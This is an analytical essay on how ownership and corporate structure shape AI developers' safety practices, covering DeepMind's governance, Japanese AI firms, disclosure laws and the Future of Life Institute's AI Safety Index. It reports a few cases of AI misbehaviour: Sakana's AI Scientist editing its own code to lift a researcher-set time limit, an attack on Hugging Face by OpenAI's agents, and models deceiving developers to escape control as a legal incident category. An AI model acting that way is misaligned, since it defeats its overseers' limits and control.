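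Google went from withholding a chatbot to announcing one within a few months. DeepMind described a chatbot called Sparrow in September 2022 but did not release it. That December, just after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff that the company moved more conservatively than a start-up because it faced more "reputational risk". After ChatGPT began to look like a threat to its search business, Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. An error in the advertisement helped wipe about $100 billion off Alphabet's value in a day. Bloomberg later reported that employees who tested Bard had urged managers not to launch it.

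Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote *The Infinity Machine*, a history of DeepMind, thinks the incentives for gradual release "crumbled" once consumers embraced ChatGPT. Five months later, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told Mallaby, "This is wartime," according to a LessWrong book review.

### DeepMind's attempts at independence

Google bought DeepMind, a four-year-old London company, in 2014. Its founders obtained promises that their technology would not be used for military or surveillance purposes and that an ethics board would oversee its use. Mustafa Suleyman, one of the founders, pressed hardest for the board. Google never published a list of its members. According to later accounts, the board met once, in 2015, at the headquarters of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Musk helped found OpenAI a few months later.

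In 2016 DeepMind tried outside oversight again on a smaller scale, appointing a panel of independent reviewers for its work with British hospitals. It also assured patients that their records would not be connected to Google's services. Two years later Google took over the health team, and the panel ended. The reviewers had criticised DeepMind in public, so they were a real check while they lasted, but Google could end the arrangement by reorganising.

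The founders' most ambitious plan would have changed which legal rules applied to DeepMind. In 2017 they told staff that it would become a "global interest company", a phrase with no legal meaning. In later talks with Google, they sought to make it a company limited by guarantee, a form that has members instead of shareholders and that British charities often use. Alphabet would have kept funding DeepMind and received an exclusive licence to its technology, subject to limits on military and surveillance uses. Without shares, Alphabet would have lost the usual way to replace the directors.

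Alphabet called off the talks in April 2021, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. DeepMind's managers had also proposed a partial spin-out, but they got an ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives. Alphabet had little reason to agree to more independence, since it would have kept funding a laboratory it no longer controlled.

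In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its AI research group in California. Hassabis took charge of the combined unit, Google DeepMind, gaining staff, computing power and responsibility for Google's main commercial models. Two years later the Financial Times reported that the unit was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months to avoid helping competitors.

### One share and two directors

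The British company, DeepMind Technologies Limited, still exists. According to its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024, it has issued a single share with a face value of a hundredth of a penny, which is owned by a holding company whose ultimate parent is Alphabet. Hassabis is not one of the two directors. All of the company's £1.3 billion turnover came from other Alphabet companies that pay for its research, and Google LLC has promised in writing to support it for at least another twelve months.

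Section 172, the British rule on directors' duties, steers DeepMind's two directors towards acting for the benefit of Alphabet, whose founders hold most of the votes. The duty to have regard to employees hardly applies, because other Alphabet companies employ the whole workforce, as DeepMind's *Directors' Duties under section 172 of the Companies Act* explains. Management reports to Alphabet's board on research partnerships and compliance, and the subsidiary's directors receive the same information.

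DeepMind's annual report names three main risks: competition in a fast-changing market, new laws, and the loss of talented staff. It does not list harm to the public from a model. Large British companies must publish a statement of how their directors met their duty under section 172. DeepMind's statement is about a page long and does not mention testing or releasing models.

### The union

DeepMind's staff are now seeking through collective bargaining some of what the founders failed to negotiate. Nolan (2026) reports in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that in late April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". More than 600 Google employees signed a letter against the deal. Within days, members of the Communication Workers Union at DeepMind voted by 98% to ask Google to recognise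 their union and Unite. The vote included only existing union members, not all DeepMind staff.

They want Google to restore its 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaches international norms, which it dropped in February 2025. They also want an independent ethics body and the right to refuse projects on moral grounds.

Google turned down voluntary recognition on 19 May but offered talks through Acas, a state-backed conciliation service, according to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). Reuters reported that if such talks fail, unions can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent body that can impose recognition. In November a third union, Prospect, won permission to recruit in Google's British offices after a change in the law, according to Stan's *Google opens its UK offices to union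 recruiters* (2026).

According to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), a ballot of about 1,200 London staff was approaching by 1 December. The union needs more yes votes than no votes.

Winning compulsory recognition would give the union less than its members want. When Google refused recognition, it described the request as one to bargain "on pay, hours and holiday", according to AFP's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*. Compulsory recognition covers only those subjects, and Steinhorn reports that management is now relying on the same limit. Google could agree to discuss more, but the law would not force it to negotiate over who uses Gemini or when a model launches.

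The staff may get more influence from being hard to replace. One researcher told Nolan that employees' leverage had always come from making controversial projects too costly to continue. The union has talked of research strikes in which staff would stop work on Gemini, which could delay a release even if no director was willing to. However, British law protects strikers only if the dispute is mainly about matters such as working conditions or the allocation of duties. A demand to refuse weapons work might qualify, but a demand for three more months of safety testing would be less likely to.

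The campaign is also mostly about military customers. An employee told Steinhorn that people in the United States seemed more worried about existential risk from AI, so it is unclear how hard a recognised union would press on testing or the pace of development.

The union drive has already had some effect on secrecy. Sofia Liguori, a researcher who took part, resigned over military work and published her contract, which barred her for life from expressing negative opinions about DeepMind. OpenAI had dropped a similar term in 2024. After the publicity, DeepMind began considering amending the clause, including for people who had already signed it.

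### Google's release documents

A model card is a document that describes what a model can do, how its developer tested it and where it fails. Google researchers helped invent the format in 2018. On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card. It called the release experimental and said it would publish the card when the model became generally available.

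Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April 2025, 22 days after releasing the model to the public. The card was six pages long and did not mention Google's Frontier Safety Framework, the policy under which the company tests for dangerous abilities. A fuller version with the results of those tests followed on 28 April. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking commitments it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google said it had kept them, but confirmed to TIME that it had shared the model with Britain's AI Security Institute only after releasing it.

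Google published safety documentation more quickly for its next big releases. In August 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think with a model card disclosing that the model had reached an early-warning level for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In November 2025 it released Gemini 3 Pro with a model card and a separate report on the tests under its safety framework. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a safety report by the time they release a new frontier model. Google could still try to argue that an experimental release is exempt, because the law does not count access given mainly for evaluation as a release.

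Being part of a larger company probably does not explain the gap in 2025. OpenAI has no parent company, and that April it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. Google and OpenAI were both racing, and a document that earns no revenue was easy to postpone. The parent did determine who could object. Google's framework sends test results to councils of its own staff, and the laboratory had no outside director or trustee to ask about the missing card.

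### Patient owners in Japan

Japanese companies once had a different kind of protection from impatient investors. In the decades after the Second World War, companies in a corporate group (*keiretsu*) such as Mitsubishi or Sumitomo owned small stakes in one another. They rarely sold these cross-shareholdings or voted against each other's managers. Each company also had a main bank, its leading lender, which usually owned some of its shares and might install new executives if the company got into trouble. A manager whose cautious project lost money had little to fear from shareholders, so B, what a manager personally loses from delay, was low.

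A main bank also has its own reason to prefer caution: it earns only interest, however well its borrower does. Its incentives therefore resemble those of OpenAI's early investors under the profit cap. The economists David Weinstein and Yishay Yafeh found that Japanese companies with close ties to a main bank could borrow more easily but were neither more profitable nor faster-growing than others. They suggested that the banks had steered these companies away from risky investments.

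Reformers have spent a decade dismantling this system. Governance codes introduced in 2014 and 2015 pressed investors to challenge managers and pressed companies to justify their cross-shareholdings. In 2023 the Tokyo Stock Exchange asked companies to explain how they would raise their returns, especially those whose shares were worth less than their net assets. After a price-fixing scandal, the biggest property insurers promised in 2024 to sell their cross-shareholdings. Foreign investors now own about a third of the Japanese stock market, up from around 5% in 1990. A listed Japanese company that held back a profitable model would face more questions today than in 1990.

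Japan's main AI developers still have owners that the old system would recognise.

| Developer | Main owners | What it builds |
|---|---|---|
| SB Intuitions | SoftBank Corp., a listed phone company in which SoftBank Group is the largest shareholder | Sarashina, a family of Japanese-language models |
| NTT | The government, which must by law hold at least a third, and public shareholders | tsuzumi, small models for businesses |
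| Preferred Networks | Founders, with Toyota and other industrial companies as investors | PLaMo language models, chips and industrial AI |
| Sakana AI | Founders, with venture funds, Nvidia and Japan's three largest banks as investors | Research systems and AI for banks and government |

Toyota put about ¥10.5 billion into Preferred Networks in 2017 to get help with self-driving cars and robots. Sakana AI's investors include both venture funds and banks, and the banks want to use its technology. Investors who are also customers can wait longer for a profit than a venture fund, which has to sell its shares within a decade or so. They also suffer directly if the product is unreliable.

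### SoftBank on both sides

SoftBank builds Japanese models through SB Intuitions, and its parent group is one of OpenAI's largest investors. In February 2026 SoftBank Group agreed to invest another $30 billion in OpenAI, which would bring its total to almost $65 billion for a stake of about 13%. If a hypothetical delay cost OpenAI $1 billion, SoftBank Group would bear about $130 million of the loss.

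SoftBank cannot order OpenAI to hurry, because the OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors. SoftBank's influence comes from money it has not yet paid. In 2025, for example, half of its planned investment depended on OpenAI's restructuring. SoftBank has borrowed heavily to invest in OpenAI and has to repay its lenders whether or not OpenAI has a new model to sell. This makes it a far less patient owner than the traditional Japanese shareholder.

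The group's two roles could also weaken its own laboratory. SoftBank sells OpenAI's technology to Japanese companies through a joint venture, so SB Intuitions competes with a stronger product sold by the same group. SoftBank can tolerate delays to its own models, and it gains little from spending heavily to make them powerful or safe. Whether its managers think this way is not public.

The government nevertheless wants a stronger domestic model. In December 2025 the Japanese press reported a plan to spend about ¥1 trillion over five years on a new company that would draw engineers from SoftBank, Preferred Networks and elsewhere to build a model with a trillion parameters. Nikkei reported in April 2026 that SoftBank, NEC, Honda and Sony had set up such a company. Its shareholders would be large corporate groups that want AI for their own robots and machines, and the state would pay for much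 of the computing power. The government could make safety tests a condition of funding, but its stated purpose is to reduce Japan's dependence on foreign AI, which is a reason to move quickly.

### More safety, or only a later start?

Japanese developers started late. NTT began selling tsuzumi in March 2024, 16 months after ChatGPT appeared, and its main version had seven billion parameters, a small fraction of the number in the leading models. Patient ownership may have contributed, which would fit Weinstein and Yafeh's findings on main banks. But Japan also had fewer AI chips, less venture capital and less text in its own language to train on, and nobody has separated these causes.

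There is little evidence of extra safety work. SoftBank, NTT and Preferred Networks were among the first 20 organisations to answer a questionnaire on AI risk management that the OECD published in 2025. The answers are self-reported and do not show what each company spent. No Japanese developer is known to have held back a model because of a dangerous ability, though developers of small models have few occasions to do so.

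Sakana AI made the most candid disclosure, reporting in 2024 that its AI Scientist, a system that runs experiments and writes papers, had edited its own code to extend a time limit the researchers had set. Sakana recommended running such systems in a sandbox. It was then a year-old start-up, so its candour is weak evidence of how corporate groups affect disclosure.

Older industries show more clearly whether patient owners prevent harm. Mitsubishi Motors belonged to one of the strongest corporate groups in Japan. In 2000 it admitted that it had hidden customers' complaints about defects for more than two decades. In 2002 a wheel came off one of its lorries in Yokohama and killed a woman. When more concealment came to light in 2004, Mitsubishi's heavy-industry company, trading house and bank put in new capital, which kept the carmaker in business. In 2016 Mitsubishi Motors admitted to cheating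 on fuel-economy tests. The managers who hid the defects had little reason to fear that such loyal owners would sell.

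## What developers must disclose, and how their records compare

Managers at Mitsubishi Motors could hide defects for years because outsiders relied on them for the facts. Regulators, investors and users rely on AI developers' managers in the same way, except where a law forces disclosure. The disclosures required by company and securities law are mostly for investors, while those required by the newer AI safety laws are for regulators and the public.

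### What investors can find out

American securities law requires a listed company to describe its material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would think important. People who buy shares can sue over a misleading prospectus, which gave Anthropic a reason to include its warnings about dangerous models in its own.

Securities disclosure rules protect investors' money, which is a poor proxy for public safety. If tests showed that a model could help an amateur build a weapon, a publicly traded company would have to disclose the danger only to the extent that a lawsuit or a ban might hurt its business. It could do so in a general warning that leaves out the test results. OpenAI is a private company, so it doesn't have to publish even a general warning.

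The reports that Delaware requires from public benefit corporations (PBCs) add little, since they go to shareholders only once every two years. Sustainability reporting looks more promising because it covers a company's effects on other people, but neither the EU's rules nor Hong Kong's require companies to report the results of tests for dangerous abilities. The EU's rules cover harm to consumers, which could include a chatbot that encourages self-harm, but in December 2025 negotiators agreed to limit them to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover. Hong Kong's exchange requires a yearly report on environmental and social matters from every listed company, including MiniMax and Zhipu.

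### What safety laws require

California's SB 53 covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties fall on developers whose revenue, counting affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text. A large developer must:

- publish and follow a framework that explains how it finds and limits catastrophic risks;
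- publish a report with each new frontier model, summarising its risk assessments and how far outside evaluators took part;
- send the state a summary of its assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months;
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

The developer sets its own thresholds and safeguards, and the law does not require it to hold back a model. Much of what it reports stays private, because incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law. The state will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027.

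The definition of an incident is narrow too. Most of it covers only events that involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to escape control in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe, and does so outside a test designed to provoke such behavior. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents hurt nobody physically, so it might not have qualified as an incident.

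New York's RAISE Act follows California closely and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The main differences, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, are that developers must report incidents within 72 hours and large private developers must tell a state office who owns 5% or more of them. This would require OpenAI to name its main owners. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that legislators have already cut the fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million.

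In July 2026 Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI safety law and the first to require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits start in 2028, and the fines match New York's (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three laws amount to a national standard, since developers will use and sell their models in all three states. OpenAI wants Congress to build a federal framework on these laws (*A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI*, 2026). California's law does not apply where federal law preempts it.

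The EU's AI Act goes further than California's law. Its strictest duties are presumed to apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep documents ready for the European Commission, which enforces these rules across the EU, including in Germany. Signing a voluntary code of practice is one way to show compliance. In 2025 Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

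In China, developers register public chatbots and submit security assessments to officials. The Future of Life Institute notes that no binding national rule there yet addresses frontier risks. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 tells businesses to cooperate with government policy and lets officials investigate harm and give advice, but sets no fines. Britain has no statute on frontier models. Its AI Security Institute tests them by agreement with developers. The government promised in 2024 to legislate but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

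| Source of the duty | What a developer must disclose | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| US securities law | Listed companies: material risks, to the public | Buyers' losses, plus regulators' fines |
| Delaware PBC statute | Progress on the public benefit, to shareholders every two years | No fixed fine |
| EU sustainability rules | Largest companies: effects on the environment, workers and consumers | Set by each member state |
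| California SB 53 | Framework and model reports to the public; incidents and internal-use risks to the state | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Much the same, plus large owners of private developers | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | Much the same, plus a yearly audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Risk assessments, documentation and serious incidents, mostly to the Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
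| Chinese AI and data rules | Registration and security assessments, to officials | 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover; suspension of the service |
| Japan's AI Promotion Act | No fixed disclosure; a duty to cooperate | None |
| United Kingdom | Nothing specific to frontier models | None |

The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is a thousandth of the $1 billion cost of delay in the earlier hypothetical example. Three per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 is about $1 billion, so a European fine could match that cost.

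### How safety law narrows the effect of corporate form

These laws apply to developers based on their computing power, revenue and market, so Anthropic and Meta have the same duties in California regardless of their charters. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 and published its safety document three weeks later, it broke only voluntary promises. A company that did the same today would risk a fine, whether or not its board cared about safety. Because its rivals must also comply, a careful company no longer falls behind by preparing these disclosures.

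Developers' records have already converged somewhat. By June 2026, five of the nine developers that the Future of Life Institute grades had published safety frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI are PBCs, while Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI belong to ordinary corporations. All five published or updated fuller versions as American and European deadlines approached.

Corporate form can still affect whatever the law leaves to the developer, including how strict its thresholds are, how much it spends on safety and whether it delays a release. The institute's reviewers found that xAI's framework had no procedure linking its danger thresholds to release decisions. California requires a developer to describe how it makes these decisions, but a vague description might be enough. The Illinois audits will check whether a developer complies with its own framework, so a company with an undemanding one could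 pass easily.

A legal minimum can also make companies more careful about what they promise. SB 53 fines a developer for breaking its own framework, so an ambitious framework gives it more ways to break the law than a modest one would. Axios read the July grades as a sign that voluntary safety commitments were eroding before governments had put a durable alternative in place. SB 53 is part of that alternative, but it may speed up the erosion, because companies now take a legal risk when they promise more than they are sure they can deliver.

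### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI has separated its legal duties from its other promises. Critics worried that only its Frontier Governance Framework (FGF) of May 2026, and not the older Preparedness Framework, would bind the company, and the FGF confirms this for California. OpenAI writes in the introduction that "this FGF is our Frontier AI Framework" under the state's law, and that it designed the document to meet "baseline legal requirements". The FGF is also the public summary of the framework that the European code requires.

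| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Voluntary | The framework California can enforce |
| Models covered | Those for release; at the Critical level, also those in development | Those released outside the company, and some internal risks |
| Harmful manipulation | No longer a tracked category since April 2025 | Covered, though OpenAI calls its approach exploratory |
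| If the danger is too great | Safeguards needed during development as well as before release | No release until safeguards bring the risk down |
| Review | At least once a year | Assessment every year, material changes published within 30 days |

The binding document is weaker on the most important point, because it contains no promise to stop developing a model, but it is stronger in other respects. For example, OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its voluntary framework a year before the European code brought the category back by requiring every signatory to address the risk of harmful manipulation.

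Under the OpenAI document, the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the legal provider of OpenAI's most capable models in the EU, also oversees systemic risk for European purposes. Material changes to the framework go to that board as well as to the foundation's Safety and Security Committee. The Irish directors have a legal reason to ask about a model, while directors of local subsidiaries elsewhere have almost no reason to. The American parent still appoints the Irish directors.

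A $1 million fine is too small to explain why OpenAI would want a modest binding text, but breaking a safety law has larger indirect consequences. Directors who learn that the company is breaking the law face a stronger oversight claim than directors who merely approved a risky product, and European fines run to hundreds of millions of dollars. A second document lets OpenAI keep its more ambitious promises without making each one a legal duty.

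The voluntary promises still have some legal weight, however, because SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. If OpenAI announced that it was following the Preparedness Framework while ignoring it, California could argue that the announcement was misleading. OpenAI would avoid the problem by rewriting the framework before departing from it.

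Anthropic, like OpenAI, has written a separate document for regulators. In its answers to the institute's survey, it pointed to a Frontier Compliance Framework from February 2026, which it keeps alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Both companies have controllers with a public mission, but they still separated what they promise from what a state can enforce.

### The AI Safety Index

The most detailed comparison of developers' records is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, whose latest edition came out in July 2026. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six domains, using public documents, press reports, outside benchmarks and a survey of the companies. Seven experts then graded the domains they knew best, deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the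 six domain scores, on a scale where an A is 4.0, a C is 2.0 and an F is 0.

| Developer | Controller | Overall | Current harms | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | 2.66 (C+) | B- | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | 2.28 (C) | C | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | 2.01 (C) | C | C- | B- |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | 1.32 (D+) | D- | D+ | D+ |
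| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Founders' group | 0.88 (D-) | C- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | Alibaba | 0.87 (D-) | C- | D- | D |
| xAI | Elon Musk | 0.65 (F) | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng | 0.47 (F) | D- | F | D- |
| Mistral (France) | Founders and private investors | 0.33 (F) | F | F | D- |

The remaining domains are risk assessment, safety frameworks and existential safety. No developer scored above a D+ in existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of far more capable systems.

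The institute admits that companies control most of the evidence and that it must assume their official reports are truthful. Reviewers disagreed about how to grade companies that had neither a whistleblowing policy nor any reported case of retaliation. Some found too little evidence to grade, while others counted the lack of reported retaliation in the companies' favor.

Few other scorecards are as broad as the Index. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates the quality of companies' published risk management. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. The order resembles the Index's, but the two are not fully independent, because the institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence in the Index's safety frameworks domain. The institute also draws on AI Lab Watch, a site that tracked companies' safety research until September 2025.

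Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only disclosure and covers a different mix of companies. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. IBM, an ordinary listed corporation that sells AI to businesses, scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14. Corporate customers want documentation before they buy, which may explain IBM's score better than its charter does.

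### Safety staff and computing power

No frontier developer publishes a full safety budget, so the available figures cover single teams or programmes. The best known dates from July 2023, when OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI smarter than people and pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power covered only what it had secured by July 2023, so the promised amount would shrink as a share of the total as the company bought more chips. If OpenAI's computing power grew eightfold, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be only 2.5% of the new total. The timetable was also unclear. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites one person familiar with the team's work, who said nobody ever explained whether the team would get 5% a year, 20% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and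 most of it in the fourth year.

The team got far less computing power than it would have if OpenAI had delivered the promised amount steadily. Six sources told Kahn that the team's share never came close to 20%, and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. About 25 people remained on it, roughly 3% of OpenAI's staff the previous November, though other employees also worked on safety.

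No controller or law could make OpenAI keep its pledge. It was a public announcement rather than a contract, so the researchers who depended on it could not enforce it. Today SB 53 would cover such a pledge only if the company wrote it into its binding framework.

OpenAI's August 2026 estimate that its new monitoring adds about 20% overhead is more precise. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) defines this overhead as a share of the inference being monitored. Inference is the computing a model uses when it runs, rather than during training. If, hypothetically, the monitored work took up a tenth of the company's computing power, the monitoring would use about 2% of the total. The two 20% figures therefore measure different things. The monitoring figure describes computing that OpenAI says it already uses, which makes it better evidence than a pledge.

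Staff numbers are no easier to compare. When the institute asked how many technical staff worked mainly on safety, only Zhipu gave a number, "10+". Those staff work on immediate product safety, such as blocking attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named or described their teams without giving numbers. Zhipu's figure would be just over 1% of its workforce before it listed on the stock market, so disclosing it makes the company look worse than those that gave no figure.

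In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation promised to spend at least $1 billion within a year, out of a planned $25 billion for health and for making society more resilient to AI. Some of this money will pay for independent testing and safety research. It is charitable spending outside the company, so it does not show how much OpenAI spends on making its own models safe.

### How long testers get

Testing time is the closest thing to a public measure of deployment pace. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after about six months of safety work. The Washington Post reported that the company compressed the main safety tests of GPT-4o into a single week in May 2024. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week with o3. Testing had become more automated, so a shorter period does not necessarily mean proportionally less testing.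 However, people who had worked on GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous abilities had emerged only after two months.

By 2026, outside testers could expect a little more time. The institute asked companies for the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had before a release. Two companies answered, and both chose the option for more than two weeks and up to three. Outside testers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind had higher usage limits than ordinary customers, but their usage was still capped.

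Disclosure can matter even when a model has not been released. OpenAI told the institute that staff across the company had begun using its model before outside testing finished. The company also has no written policy of notifying an outside authority when tests find an unacceptable risk in a model that it then does not release. Zhipu reported that its policy requires it to tell the regulator, and Google DeepMind states in its framework that it aims to inform governments.

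Google DeepMind also admitted in the survey that it had made minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety tests. The published model card did not mention them. The changes may well have been harmless, but without the survey nobody outside the company would have known about them.

### Grades by type of control

The Future of Life Institute classes Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba Cloud all as for-profit companies. The groups below also separate them by country and by who controls them.

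| Type of control | Developers | Average score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, with a foundation or trust | Anthropic, OpenAI | 2.47 | 2.28–2.66 |
| American, with founders in control | Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | 1.33 | 0.65–2.01 |
| Chinese, with founders or a parent company | Zhipu, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek | 0.74 | 0.47–0.88 |
| French, private | Mistral | 0.33 | – |

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies with a mission-holding controller, have a higher average grade than any other group, and the American groups are more than a full grade apart. But grades within the founder-controlled group vary by 1.36, more than the 1.14 gap between its average and that of Anthropic and OpenAI. Google DeepMind's grade is closer to OpenAI's than OpenAI's is to Anthropic's.

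A rough calculation suggests that marks for unusual company structure, one of the 37 indicators, explain very little of Anthropic's and OpenAI's lead over Meta and xAI. Converting the published letter grades to numbers gives a gap between the two groups of about 1.2 across all six domains, 1.1 without governance, and slightly less without governance and information sharing. On current harms, the domain that depends least on companies' own documents, the gap widens to about 1.45 because Meta and xAI did so badly.

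On current harms, the Chinese developers Zhipu and Alibaba Cloud got a C-, just below the C that OpenAI and Google DeepMind received. Their overall scores are far lower because four of the other domains depend heavily on published frameworks, test reports and policies, and Chinese developers submit much of that material to officials instead of publishing it. The institute gave reviewers a summary of Chinese law to correct for this, but reviewers still can't grade documents that only regulators have seen.

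### Why the gap doesn't prove that structure works

Nine companies are too few to separate the effect of structure from chance, so the ranking is suggestive at best. If the ranking were random, the two companies with a foundation or trust would have a 1 in 36 chance of taking the top two places. Among the five American companies, which share more of their law and business conditions, the chance would be 1 in 10.

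Founders also chose these structures, so, as with PBCs, a good record may come from the founders rather than the structure. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over disagreements about safety, and they would probably have run a careful company as an ordinary corporation. Anthropic's trust could still matter if the founders left or changed their minds.

Wealth may also explain part of the ranking. The top three developers can afford large safety teams, while Mistral and DeepSeek have far less money. Differences in law also complicate the comparison. Mistral came last although it operates under the EU's AI Act, but the Commission could not fine anyone under the Act's rules on general-purpose models until August, two months after the institute stopped collecting evidence.

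Graders can also reward disclosure itself. Answering the institute's survey is one of the indicators. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Zhipu were the five companies that answered, and they took the first five places. Companies that disclose more may also be more careful, but a company that did the same safety work without disclosing it would score lower. The reviewers also knew which company they were grading, so a good reputation could have affected their judgement of ambiguous evidence.

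### One company before and after a change

Comparing a company before and after a change in its structure avoids many of these problems, because its founders, staff and national law usually stay the same. Outside events also change over that period, so the comparison needs other developers whose structure did not change.

In October 2025, OpenAI became a PBC and dropped the cap on investors' profits. Its safety record then got worse, at least on paper. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) describes how the company removed the word "safely" from its mission statement. In February 2026, it disbanded its mission alignment team, which had worked to keep its systems safe and in line with human values, and moved the members to other roles (Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*). Its grade in the Index fell from C+ to C between the winter and summer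 editions.

Each of these is weaker evidence than it looks. The mission without "safely" matches the wording of OpenAI's 2018 charter, which predates the profit cap. The company had already disbanded the Superalignment team under the old structure, so reorganising safety teams is not new. The summer score of 2.28 is only 0.02 below a C+, so the drop may be too small to mean anything.

Competition is a more likely explanation than the new charter for OpenAI's retreat from its earlier commitments to pause. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also retreated from such commitments, and none of them changed its legal form when it did so. In April 2025, six months before its restructuring, OpenAI had already given itself room to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model.

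Some things also improved after October 2025. Not For Private Gain (2026) counts 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware extracted in return for allowing the change. In August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold and accepted the cost of the new monitoring. But the immediate cause was an embarrassing accident, and a capped-profit OpenAI might have reacted the same way.

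The events of November 2023 tested who held power at OpenAI while its legal form stayed the same. After the board failed to remove Sam Altman, Sutskever and other directors who had backed the dismissal left the board. Five of Kahn's sources said the Superalignment team's trouble getting computing power worsened afterwards, while another said the shortage had existed from the start. Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to argue for its share, so losing him may have mattered more than any rule. OpenAI also cut its testing times from months to days while a nonprofit controlled the company and the profit cap was in place.

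xAI makes a poor test. It gave up its benefit status in May 2024, and the first edition of the Index appeared that December, so nobody graded it before the change. A later change is easier to date. SpaceX bought xAI early in 2026, and Future of Life Institute grades show a fall from D in the winter edition to F in the summer. That is a drop of at least 0.35 points, and for the first time xAI did not answer the survey. But the reviewers' main complaint was that Grok had produced sexual images of real people, including children, and the new edition also had two extra indicators, on serious incidents and military use. DeepSeek fell from D to F over the same period without any change of controller.

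Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 should give a cleaner result. The company kept its founders, its trust and its Delaware charter's public benefit purpose, while OpenAI stayed private and can serve as a comparison. Researchers can now check whether Anthropic gives outside testers less time, weakens its published thresholds or reports less computing power for safety after the listing. They will also need the same figures from before the listing, but Anthropic has never published a complete set for safety spending.
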